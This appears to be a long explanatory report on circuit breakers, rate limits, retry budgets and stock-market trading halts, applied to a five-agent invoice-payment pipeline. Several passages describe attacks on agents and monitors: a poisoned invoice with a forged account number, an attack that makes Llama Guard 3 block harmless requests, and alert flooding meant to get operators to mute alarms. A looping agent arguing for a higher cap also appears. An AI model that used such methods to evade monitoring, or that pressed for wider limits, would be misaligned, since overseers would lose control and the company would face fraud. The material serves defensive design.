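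The 5% false-alarm rate in the table comes from scoring each finished run by the strongest evidence at any point in it. The early detections come from the live alert, which follows the fixed rules above, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for it. In LLM Debate, the live alert caught 79% of one type of attack within five turns, while the scoring method caught 76% over whole runs. The live alert may therefore trigger more easily than the scoring method.

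The published formulas also suggest that CASPIAN may raise alerts too easily. A change counts as abrupt if the relative change in $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ is larger than the absolute change. Since the ratio is below 1, that is true of any increase. For example, an increase from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as abrupt because the relative change is 0.02 and the absolute change is only 0.01. The requirement for a strong path is also easy to meet if a single link counts as a path, because the strongest link is never weaker than the weighted average that the detector compares it with. Removing the path requirement did change the measured results, so the program used in the experiments may be stricter than the published formulas. Anyone connecting CASPIAN to a breaker should first count its live alerts on harmless traffic.

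CASPIAN probably would not help the invoice pipeline much, because a forged account number travels down the chain in ordinary messages and every agent behaves as it would with a genuine one. An alert five turns after the attack would also come too late for a chain with four handoffs. CASPIAN seems better suited to agents that have long exchanges. But Venkatesh and colleagues did not test it against attackers who try to evade it, and detection fell to 61% when it had access only to messages.

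### What false alarms cost the invoice pipeline

Suppose each of the four handoffs has a check that wrongly flags 1% of good messages, and that these mistakes are independent. A good invoice gets through all four checks with probability $0.99^4$, or 96.1%. A breaker that trips on any alarm therefore stops about 39 good invoices a day.

If one invoice in 1,000 is corrupt and the checks catch 90% of those, they raise 0.9 real alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 45 is then real. A check that sounds accurate still gives mostly false alarms because so few invoices are corrupt.

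The damage from false alarms depends on what the breaker does when it trips. If it holds only the flagged invoice, and a clerk spends five minutes on each, false alarms take up a little over three hours of clerk time a day. If it stops the whole pipeline for ten minutes, the pipeline runs for about 15 minutes between trips and is idle 40% of the time.

Requiring several alarms before tripping makes false trips much rarer. Let the breaker at each handoff open only when five of the last 50 messages have raised an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance that a given window contains at least five is

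$$\sum_{k=5}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{50-k} \approx 0.00015,$$

or about one window in 7,000. The window moves forward with every message, which works out at roughly one false trip in 75 working days at each handoff, and one a month somewhere in the chain. The real rate would probably be higher, because false alarms tend to cluster. A large supplier that changes the layout of its invoices could cause five in a morning.

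Such a breaker still reacts fairly quickly to an agent that has gone badly wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes the Extractor misread 20% of invoices, and the check after it catches 90% of the errors. The share of messages that raise an alarm is then

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.188,$$

so five alarms take about $5/0.188 \approx 27$ messages, or 16 minutes. By then the Extractor has misread about five invoices, worth some $10,000. If it misreads only 2% of invoices, the breaker takes about a working day on average to trip.

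A single poisoned invoice raises at most one alarm at each handoff, so this breaker never trips on it. Lowering the threshold to one alarm would bring back the 39 false stops a day. No threshold solves this, because one real alarm and one false alarm produce the same count.

Breakers therefore suit faults that repeat, such as a provider outage, an agent in a loop, a bad update, a corrupted record that affects many invoices, or a hijacked agent that keeps misbehaving. A rare and expensive error needs a check that holds the individual message. The company can use both, holding every flagged invoice and opening the breaker at five alarms in 50.

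### How much to stop, and when to reopen

A breaker can cut one connection, stop one agent or stop the whole pipeline. Cutting one connection is enough when the fault is at the other end, as with a slow database, but not when the agent itself is faulty. If the breaker cuts only the handoff from the Matcher to the Approver, a faulty Matcher can keep corrupting the supplier database if it can still write to it. Stopping an agent has to include cutting off its access to tools and shared records. If a shared record is already wrong, every agent that reads it may be affected, so stopping the whole pipeline is reasonable.

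The map of the pipeline shows what each choice would interrupt. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), when one of 17 agents fails, the six that depend on it directly or indirectly are blocked and the other ten continue. The invoice pipeline has no side branches, so if the Reader stops, the other four agents soon run out of work. A narrow breaker therefore keeps less of the work going than it would in a branching system. Running separate cells for different groups of suppliers would let most payments continue if one cell stopped.

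It also helps to know which agent started the cascade. CASPIAN's top-ranked candidate for the origin was correct in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of attacks, so a breaker that stops only the suspected agent would stop the wrong one fairly often. Shaikh and colleagues use five nested breakers, covering anything from a single tool session to the entire run, so that a wider one can act when a narrower one hasn't solved the problem. Reid and colleagues extend the idea to agents from many organisations and compare it to trading halts on stock exchanges.

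A tripped breaker can still let some work continue. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating hospital care, has a breaker that reduces what the agents may do on their own and sends the remaining tasks to people. The invoice company could similarly let the agents prepare payments while staff release them. But 100 invoices arrive every hour, and releasing them at three minutes each would occupy five clerks, so this works only for short periods or for the largest payments.

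A breaker that tripped on wrong content needs a harder test than a single trial request before it closes. If the Extractor still misreads 20% of invoices, one trial invoice has an 81% chance of raising no alarm. A better test is a set of old invoices with known answers, which never reach the Payer. If the set has 14 invoices, an agent with a 20% error rate has a $0.8^{14}$, or about 4%, chance of getting them all right. The breaker should also clear its counts when it closes, given the effect of leftover state in *Maat*. Repairing whatever the fault has already changed is a separate job that has to come before any restart.

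### Tripping a breaker on purpose

An outsider who can trigger alarms can also stop the pipeline. If the breaker trips at five alarms in 50 messages, an attacker can trip it by sending five suspicious invoices within half an hour. The invoices don't need to pass the checks, because the attacker wants them to be flagged. Payments of $200,000 an hour are then delayed until the breaker closes.

Model-based checks are particularly exposed because an attacker may be able to make them reject harmless text. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed this with models that screen requests for unsafe content. Adding a short, innocent-looking phrase to the template around users' requests made one such model, Llama Guard 3, block more than 97% of the requests. The attack required access to both the template and the inner workings of the screening model, so somebody who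 can only send invoices would find it harder. A hijacked agent that writes part of the text a judge reads would be better placed to carry it out.

Attackers can also flood operators with alarms to get them to switch the alarms off. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a fleet of 20 agents that each raise four alerts an hour. Operators who receive 80 alerts an hour may mute them all, and an attacker can then work unobserved. Operators can easily disable circuit breakers too. One setting in Netflix's *HystrixCommandProperties* keeps the breaker closed however many requests fail. Such an override is useful when a breaker malfunctions, but it should require a second person's approval and turn itself off after an hour or so.

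The invoice company can make the breaker harder to trip deliberately by counting at most one alarm per supplier in each window. A single sender then can't open the breaker, although a fraudster who impersonates five suppliers still can. Invoices from new or unverified senders could go through a separate queue with its own breaker, so that tripping it delays only those invoices. An alarm from a judge model alone could hold an individual invoice without counting towards a stop of the whole pipeline. Stopping the pipeline would require harder evidence, such as account numbers that contradict the company's records. Each rule also makes the breaker slower to react to a real fault that arrives by the same route.

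## Setting rate limits, spending caps and retry rules

Rate limits and spending caps apply all the time, so they reduce the damage even from a fault that nobody has noticed, whereas a circuit breaker acts only after it detects a problem. Limits and caps are hard to set because they must be low enough to reduce that damage without interrupting normal work.

### How a token bucket works

A token bucket is a common way to enforce a rate limit. The tokens here are permits, not the units of text that models read. Each action uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the action has to wait or fail. The engineer sets the refill rate $r$ and the capacity $b$, which is the most tokens the bucket can hold. Over a period $T$, the limiter allows at most $b + rT$ actions.

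Suppose the Payer's bucket refills at two tokens a minute and holds ten. After a stall, the Approver releases 14 approvals at once.

| Time | New approvals | Tokens available | Payments sent | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 10:01 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10:02 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10:03 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10:04 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The capacity lets most of the burst through immediately, and the refill rate clears the rest in four minutes. But an attacker can use the capacity too. A full bucket allows ten payments on top of the 120 an hour allowed by a refill rate of two tokens a minute, so the worst hour costs $260,000 instead of $240,000.

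Deducting one limiter token per action is crude when actions differ in size. A model call may read 1,000 text tokens or 100,000, so a limiter for model calls can deduct in proportion to the call's length or price instead, and a limiter for payments can deduct in proportion to the dollar amount.

A limit in one place can also move an overload somewhere else. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* lists this as a drawback of throttling only at a system's entrance. If the Payer slows down and the Reader doesn't, approved payments pile up between them, so the Reader should stop accepting invoices once, say, 50 payments are waiting.

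### How retries multiply load

Retries are useful, as the HiveMind tests showed, but they multiply when several layers of software each retry. In an example from Google, a web page, a frontend and a backend each make up to four attempts (the first try and three retries). One user click can then send $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ requests to a database that is already overloaded.

An agent adds its own layer of retries. Suppose the database driver makes up to four attempts at each query, the tool around it calls the driver up to four times, and the Matcher tries its original query plus up to three rewordings. One lookup can again produce 64 queries. An engineer can find the first two numbers in the code, but the third depends on the model's behavior.

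Google's *Handling Overload* recommends that only the layer directly above the failing one retry. When that layer stops retrying, it returns an "overloaded; don't retry" error, and the layers above it don't retry either. In an agent pipeline, ordinary software should respond to this error by suspending the task, as it does when a circuit breaker is open.

The layer that does retry should wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that clients that failed together don't all come back together. NVIDIA's *Request Rejection*, part of the documentation for a system that serves language models, includes code for this. After failed attempt $n$, counting from zero, the client waits

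$$\min(60,\ 2^n + U) \text{ seconds},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The first four waits are roughly 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 8.5 seconds. A random part of one second is small for a large group, though. If 100 agents fail at the same moment, they all make their fifth attempt between 15 and 19 seconds later, apart from the time the calls themselves take. Drawing each whole wait at random, from zero up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, would spread those attempts over 30 seconds with a slightly shorter average delay.

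*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes what happens without these controls. Agents that all retry after a fixed interval, such as one second, repeatedly hit the provider's rate limit at the same time, and the company pays for partly finished answers. The accompanying simulation sends 100 simultaneous calls to a provider that accepts 15 a minute.

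Backoff alone would not get those calls answered. At 15 a minute, 100 calls take more than six minutes however they are spaced, but NVIDIA's example code makes its fifth and last attempt within about 20 seconds, so around 85 of the agents would give up without an answer. A long shortage needs a queue, since backoff is suited to brief interruptions.

Google also limits the total number of retries. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a service rejects most requests, the first rule alone lets traffic nearly triple, but the two together hold it to about 1.1 times its normal level. The five invoice agents make 50 model calls a minute. If the provider were failing and each call were tried three times, it would receive 150 calls a minute, well over the account's limit of 100. Adding the 10% rule would hold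 the total to about 55.

A token bucket can enforce the retry budget if each first attempt adds a tenth of a token and each retry uses a whole one. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) suggests a related approach, in which a circuit breaker stops only retries and first attempts continue whatever the failure rate. This avoids the risk that an ordinary caller-side breaker will make a partial outage worse.

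A retry budget won't catch replanning, because a reworded query looks like a first attempt. The software should therefore also count every call an agent makes for one invoice. Payment orders need an even stricter rule, because an order that timed out may have gone through, and a blind retry could pay the supplier twice.

### Throttling at the caller

A client can also hold back calls before they reach an overloaded service. In Google's version, each client counts the requests it has attempted in the last two minutes and the number the service accepted. It then blocks each new request with probability

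$$p = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{requests} - K \times \text{accepts}}{\text{requests} + 1}\right).$$

Google usually sets $K$ to 2. The invoice agents attempt 100 calls in two minutes, so the client rejects no calls while the provider accepts at least 50. If the provider accepts 30, the probability of rejection is $(100-60)/101$, or about 40%. If it accepts none, the probability is 99%. The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability below 100% so that the client never throttles itself to zero, as a comment in Apache Beam's *Source code for apache_beam.io.components.adaptive_throttler* explains. The few calls that still go out will show when the provider has recovered, so the client doesn't need the separate half-open state of a circuit breaker.

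Blocked calls still count as requests, so an agent that responds to blocking by making more calls raises its own chance of being blocked. This is the right effect for a Matcher that keeps replanning.

Google notes that the rule works less well for clients that call rarely. One invoice agent makes only about 20 calls in two minutes, so the company would do better to apply the formula to its whole account with the provider. To avoid blocking urgent and trivial work alike, Google gives every request one of four levels of importance and rejects the least important first. Any requests needed to complete the original one inherit its level. A sub-agent working on a payment would then keep the payment's priority, while a monthly report would wait.

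Agents need to pass on deadlines in the same way. If a task has 30 seconds and the first server uses seven, Google recommends giving the next one 23 seconds rather than a new allowance. Otherwise, agents further down the chain can make model calls for an answer nobody is waiting for.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its initial cause is gone. It starts in a system that can handle its normal load but has little spare capacity to recover from a shock. A trigger, such as a short burst of traffic, overloads the system. A sustaining effect, such as retries, then creates enough extra work to keep it overloaded after the burst ends.

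Companies often run systems in this vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, more than half of which were sustained by retries. Where a report gave the length of the outage, four to ten hours was the most common range.

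Language-model services can fail this way too. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sent calls to a model-serving engine at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Each client gave up on an attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times. If every call used all four attempts, the 60% load would grow to 240% of capacity, so retries could keep the engine overloaded after the surge ended. The table shows what happened after the surge on all three models they tested.

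| Set-up | Did service recover? | What clients received |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | Yes | Nearly all new calls on time again after recovery |
| Retries | No | No answers to calls that arrived after the surge |
| Retries, with abandoned calls cancelled | No | Answers to 12–38% of those calls |
| Retries limited to 10% of first attempts | Yes | Many calls from the surge itself went unanswered |
| Retries attached to the original call | Yes | Every call answered, some late |

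Cancelling abandoned calls can still leave much of an engine's work wasted. In the one model traced in detail, retries waited in the queue so long that the engine typically began work on them less than half a second before they timed out. Between 79% and 85% of its work on prompts went to calls that it later aborted.

In the last set-up, a program in front of the engine connects each retry to the original call if that call is still running. Cancelling abandoned calls immediately left retries with nothing to connect to, but waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed the problem. This method is probably the better choice for an agent that can't continue without its answer. A retry budget is simpler and suits work that can be dropped and resubmitted later.

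Zhang and Wang's test conditions were harsher than many real ones. They used artificial traffic on a single processor, and their two-minute deadline covered the whole attempt. OpenAI's Python library waits up to ten minutes by default for each new piece of data, so its clients would give up less often. It also retries only twice, but if the original requests used 60% of capacity, making three attempts at each would still bring the load to 180%.

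Agents can keep an engine overloaded without any retries. An agent resends most of its conversation with every call, and engines save time by storing their earlier work on that text. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded coding agents sent a median of 25,600 tokens per call, and that 98% of all prompt tokens repeated the previous call. If too many conversations are in progress, the engine runs out of room to store this work and has to process old text again. Each agent then takes longer to finish while new agents keep arriving, so the number of conversations in progress grows further.

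Lu and colleagues doubled the arrival rate of new sessions for ten minutes. In the hour after arrivals returned to normal, the engine's useful output was 17 sessions, compared with 138 without the surge. A 33% surge did no lasting harm. In a separate test with a burst of short sessions, ending the sessions left over from the burst restored service within two minutes.

The limit here should be on tasks in progress. Limiting calls per minute would be a poor defence, because after the surge the engine still completed 80% as many calls as it would have otherwise, even while most of the sessions were failing. The average number of tasks in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each task takes. The invoice pipeline receives 100 invoices an hour, so if each takes three minutes, five are in progress on average. If a slow provider stretches that to 30 minutes, the number rises to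 50. A cap of 15 would keep the other 35 in an ordinary queue, where they don't compete for the model.

### Loops, sub-agents and token bills

Reid and colleagues recommend telling agents to ask for clarification instead of guessing. But without a cap on these requests, two agents can keep asking each other questions. For example, the Matcher asks whether a total includes tax, and the Extractor replies by asking which total the Matcher means.

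Long exchanges also cost more than their length suggests, because each call resends the earlier ones. If every turn adds $m$ tokens, $n$ turns process

$$m\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. At 500 tokens a turn, ten turns come to 27,500 tokens and 40 turns to 410,000, so four times the turns cost about 15 times as much. Stored prompts make the repeated text cheaper to process but don't stop the growth. One or two rounds of questions are enough for most handoffs, and after that the invoice should go to a person.

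Sub-agents multiply faster. Suppose a framework lets each agent start three others, down to a depth of four. The total is

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.$$

Even if every agent stays within a limit of three sub-agents, a single task can involve 121 agents when delegation goes four levels below the first agent. Reducing the depth to three would cut the total to 40. A step cap on each agent doesn't help much, since 121 agents with 25 steps each can take 3,025 steps. At 10,000 tokens a step and an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the task would cost about $91.

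A safer rule is to give the whole task one allowance and have each agent share its own part with the agents it starts. If a task has a million tokens, the first agent might keep 400,000 and give 200,000 to each of three sub-agents, which must divide their share with any agents they start. The total then stays at a million however many agents are started. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that operators can't always see sub-agents or long chains of delegation, and recommends that delegations carry an expiry time and leave a record. An expiry time also limits how long sub-agents can keep running after their parent has stopped.

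Default caps may not suit a particular pipeline. The agent set-ups compared in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* stop after 25 or 40 steps. If each step is one model call, a cap of 40 would allow the overload described earlier, in which a replanning Matcher pushed the company to 107 calls a minute. A cap of 25 would hold the total to about 82, under the provider's limit of 100. Since the Matcher normally needs six calls, the company could set the cap as low as 15 and still leave room for difficult invoices.

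Spending caps fail if agents check them at the same moment. Suppose a task has $10 left and 20 agents each check whether they can afford a $5 call. All of them find enough money, and together they spend $100. To prevent this, the software should reserve each call's maximum cost before making the call and release the unused amount afterward.

The token count also has to include abandoned work. Zhang and Wang found that the serving engine's counter missed a third to half of the prompt tokens the engine had processed, because it records a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. A company that runs its own models and relies on that counter would badly underestimate the size of a retry storm.

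When an agent reaches a cap, the software should return an error and hold the task for a person. If it passed on the agent's partial output instead, the next agent might treat that output as complete, turning a visible failure into a wrong-output fault. Only staff should be able to raise a cap, since an agent stuck in a loop will usually produce a plausible reason for needing more.

### Deriving a limit from a tolerable loss

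The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity, but it gives no figures. A company can work out its own from the loss it is prepared to accept:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{action rate} \times \text{time to detection} \times \text{value per action}.$$

If a fault misdirects every payment in the invoice pipeline and staff need three hours to notice, the exposure is $100 \times 3 \times \$2{,}000 = \$600{,}000$. Suppose the company can bear a loss of $50,000. Turning the formula round gives a limit of

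$$\frac{\$50{,}000}{3 \times \$2{,}000} \approx 8 \text{ payments an hour}.$$

That would stop more than 90% of normal work, while a limit above the usual 100 an hour would not touch this fault.

A limit on a rare and risky action can be much tighter. About ten invoices a day, or one an hour, mention a new bank account. The company could allow five payments an hour to accounts that have changed in the last 30 days and hold the rest for a clerk.

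| Limit | Normal level | Exposure over three hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 payments an hour | $600,000 |
| 120 payments an hour | 100 payments an hour | $600,000 |
| 5 payments an hour to newly changed accounts | 1 payment an hour | $30,000 to such accounts |
| $10,000 an hour to newly changed accounts | $2,000 an hour | $30,000 to such accounts, whatever the amounts |

The tighter limit would rarely affect normal work. If genuine changes arrive independently at an average of one an hour, more than five will arrive in about one hour out of 1,700, or once every 170 working days. In practice they may cluster, for example when two banks merge, which would give a clerk extra work that afternoon.

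Normal work rarely reaches this limit, so reaching it is also a good alarm. A fault that sends every payment to a new account would hit the limit after about three minutes. The limiter would then hold the sixth and later payments until the hour is up, so if staff respond within half an hour, the loss is about $10,000.

The last row of the table matters if an attacker can change the amounts. The schema from the earlier example accepts invoices of up to $10,000, so five payments an hour could still cost $50,000 an hour. A cap in dollars limits that loss. The bucket's capacity also affects the total. A token bucket that holds five tokens and refills at five an hour starts full, so it would let through 20 payments in three hours, or $40,000 at $2,000 each.

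The limit depends on knowing which accounts are new, so ordinary software should compare each destination with a company record of past payments that no agent can edit. The limit would still miss a fault that pays the wrong existing supplier, and a fraudster could avoid it by changing an account and waiting 30 days before sending an invoice. Small thefts can also continue below the limit. Five payments an hour come to $100,000 a day if nobody checks, so the company should add a daily cap and have a clerk review completed payments.

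A rate limit doesn't stop a single harmful action within its allowance. It doesn't delay the first fraudulent payment, and an agent limited to deleting one file a day can still delete the supplier database. If one action could do more damage than the company can bear, the limit has to be zero until someone approves the action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such approval for system resets and for deleting critical records, and the invoice company could require it when the first payment to a new account exceeds, say, $5,000.

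## What trading halts in financial markets teach about stopping many agents

The limits described so far protect a company from its own agents. When many companies' agents trade with one another or use the same service, their combined activity can do damage even if every agent stays within its limits. Stock exchanges have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because trading programs from competing firms react to the same prices. Regulators and exchanges have published detailed accounts of what happened when they halted trading and, in some cases, when they failed to.

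### Four layers of control

US markets have several controls that can stop trading, each based on a different measurement.

| Control | What it measures | Whom it stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Fall in a share index since the previous close | Everyone trading US shares and share options | By auction after 15 minutes, or the next trading day |
| Price band | One share's price against its recent average | Everyone trading that share | After a five-minute pause |
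| Pre-trade check | Price, size and total exposure of a broker's orders | The broker or customer sending the order | With the next order that passes |
| Kill switch | Losses or runaway activity, often judged by a person | One firm or one of its programs | When the firm reconnects |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, made the current rules for market-wide halts permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither of these falls stops trading after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. Exchanges reopen by holding an auction for each stock, in which they collect orders before setting a single price for all trades.

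Price bands apply to individual stocks. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes the 2012 design, in which stocks of larger companies could not trade more than 5% away from their price over the previous five minutes, and most others had a limit of 10%. The bands doubled in width around the opening and the close, when prices tend to move more. If trading could not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in the stock paused for five minutes.

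Brokers, the firms that send orders to exchanges, are responsible for pre-trade checks. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires them to block duplicate orders, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit. These checks are the closest equivalent to the spending caps and handoff checks in an agent pipeline.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

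The most useful case for the owner of an agent pipeline involved a single firm, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new trading code in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an older function, which was still on the eighth server. That function was defective because an earlier change had disconnected the counter it used to detect when an order was complete.

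When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server. It kept sending orders to fill them, and in 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Each of Knight's orders looked valid on its own, so the fault was more like an agent producing wrong output than an agent crashing. The orders also didn't trigger a market-wide halt, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, and the index did not fall far enough.

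Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

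Staff tried to fix the problem but made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff tried to diagnose it while it continued to trade. Knight had an automatic shutdown only for certain strategies of one trading group.

The SEC suggested a simple check that Knight lacked: comparing the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. In the invoice pipeline, ordinary software between the Payer and the bank could allow only one payment per invoice and refuse any payment above the invoiced amount. This would stop an agent that kept paying the same supplier, though it would miss a single payment to the wrong account.

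### Halts that came too late or too often

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index, so they became smaller in percentage terms as the index rose. The first halt occurred on 27 October 1997, when the 350-point threshold was a drop of only 4.5%. Trading reopened after half an hour, and the market fell to the second threshold, a total decline of 7%. Regulators then switched to percentages and set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%.

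The market-wide thresholds were too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market fell 9% and then rebounded. The plunge came at around 2:45 p.m., and under the rules of the time even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30. Reid and colleagues name automated trading as a contributor to the crash, which temporarily removed about $1 trillion from share values. In response, regulators introduced pauses for single shares within weeks. In 2012 they replaced these pauses with price bands and lowered the market-wide thresholds to their present levels.

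On 24 August 2015, the single-share controls stopped trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were funds that hold many shares but trade like a single share. Other safeguards had delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares held by such funds. Without prices for those shares, traders had trouble judging what the funds were worth.

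The missing prices can't explain everything, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung sharply even though all of those shares had opened on time. Still, one safeguard probably helped set off another by removing information traders needed. A breaker in an agent pipeline could do the same if it blocked the supplier database while the Approver kept working without it.

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted less than a week in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall stopped trading for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators suspended the system the next day. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

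Part of the problem may have been that the thresholds were too close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the Chinese market for the day. On the day of the 1997 halts, the gap in the US was about 2.5 points, and the market also fell to its second threshold after reopening. The first two US thresholds are now six points apart, and none of the four halts in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, led to a second halt the same day. The times and closing prices below come from the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

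| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

Under the Chinese thresholds, trading would have ended early on at least three of these days. A few cases can't prove that spacing made the difference, but they suggest keeping the tiers of a breaker well apart. If they are close together, a system still settling after the first intervention may trip the second.

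The working group concluded that the 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that the mechanism had worked as designed and did not appear to have done harm, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether it had calmed the market. On three of the four days, the market still closed down by more than the 7% threshold, and nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without the halts.

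### Whether a threshold attracts prices

Traders who may need to sell today have an incentive to sell before the index falls to the threshold that triggers a halt, because they risk being unable to sell once trading stops. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes the index down to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, studied the effect by using a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a breaker, which is impossible with real markets. In the model, trading and price swings increase sharply as the market approaches the threshold, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The wider swings make the market more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a breaker. They report that their analysis of real market data supports these predictions.

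In the model, a breaker does harm when it blocks trades that spread risk among investors, but it can still do good when it blocks irrational speculation. Likewise, stopping a group of agents loses a lot of useful work if most of them are productive, but little if most are reacting to one another's mistakes.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found evidence that two thresholds can reinforce each other. The study examined a small group of shares that reached their individual upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits on prices became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Many proposals for agents include breakers at several levels, which may therefore need to be tested together.

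The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, analyzed detailed trading data for March 2020 and came to the opposite conclusion. It found that traders generally held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. The group's members operate circuit breakers, so they have an interest in the result.

The four US halts are also a weak test. The one on 16 March came a second after the market opened, and two others came within six minutes of the opening, following bad news overnight. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The Chinese evidence comes from just two days of trading, although *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) draws more than 30 million observations from them. The paper describes the true effects of circuit breakers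 as controversial, which is a fair summary of the evidence.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A share index is an unusually good trip signal. Thousands of traders with money at stake help set its value every second, and a sudden fall is often part of the harm that a halt is meant to limit. The invoice pipeline has no comparable signal, because a payment to the courier looks the same as any other payment.

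Exchanges also protect the signal that triggers a halt. The working group recommended that a separate organisation run a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500. An agent platform could similarly have two programs calculate its trip signal from separate logs, which would be especially useful if the agents can write to one of the logs.

Markets have a common clock and someone with the authority to stop everyone. On each of the four days in March 2020 when trading halted, exchanges and regulators were on a conference call before the halt began. More than 9,000 shares and funds then stopped trading promptly. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts had started. A company usually can't reverse the damage so easily when its agents have sent money to a stranger or deleted files.

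The invoice company has full authority over its five agents and can give them a common clock, but it has no equivalent of a market price to trigger a halt. Checks like the ones Knight should have had are more useful to it than anything like a market-wide halt.

The comparison works better for a marketplace where agents have many owners. The operator can record every transaction on one clock and suspend any participant, and the marketplace may have real prices. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that shop for insurance or energy on behalf of consumers. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The seller responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price too. The agents together destabilise the market even though each is doing what its owner wants.

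Shared resources have a similar problem even without prices. If several agents draw on one daily allowance of calls to a service, each has a reason to use as much as it needs, and the allowance may run out for all of them. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't solve this, because organisations that hold back lose out to those that don't.

US exchanges have common rules for halts, approved by one regulator, but agents on the open internet may have no common operator. Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has brought operators together to plan a halt across platforms, and that it is unclear what would legally protect an operator that interrupted everyone else's business.

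### Proposals for markets of agents

Reid and colleagues propose breakers with several tiers for shared resources and marketplaces. The operator would first slow agents down and pause the whole system only if that failed. In marketplaces, the breaker would trip based on how many agents are doing the same thing at once, such as switching sellers.

Suppose 40 companies' agents share a service that verifies bank accounts and can answer 1,000 lookups a minute. Each company normally sends 20 a minute, for a total of 800. One agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 300, bringing the total to 1,080. A breaker with only one tier would pause the service for all 40 companies. With a lower tier, the operator could limit every company to 25 lookups a minute whenever the total passes 900. The total would fall to 805, and the other 39 companies' lookups would continue as normal. Even if every company's agent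 got stuck in a loop, the limit would hold the total to 1,000.

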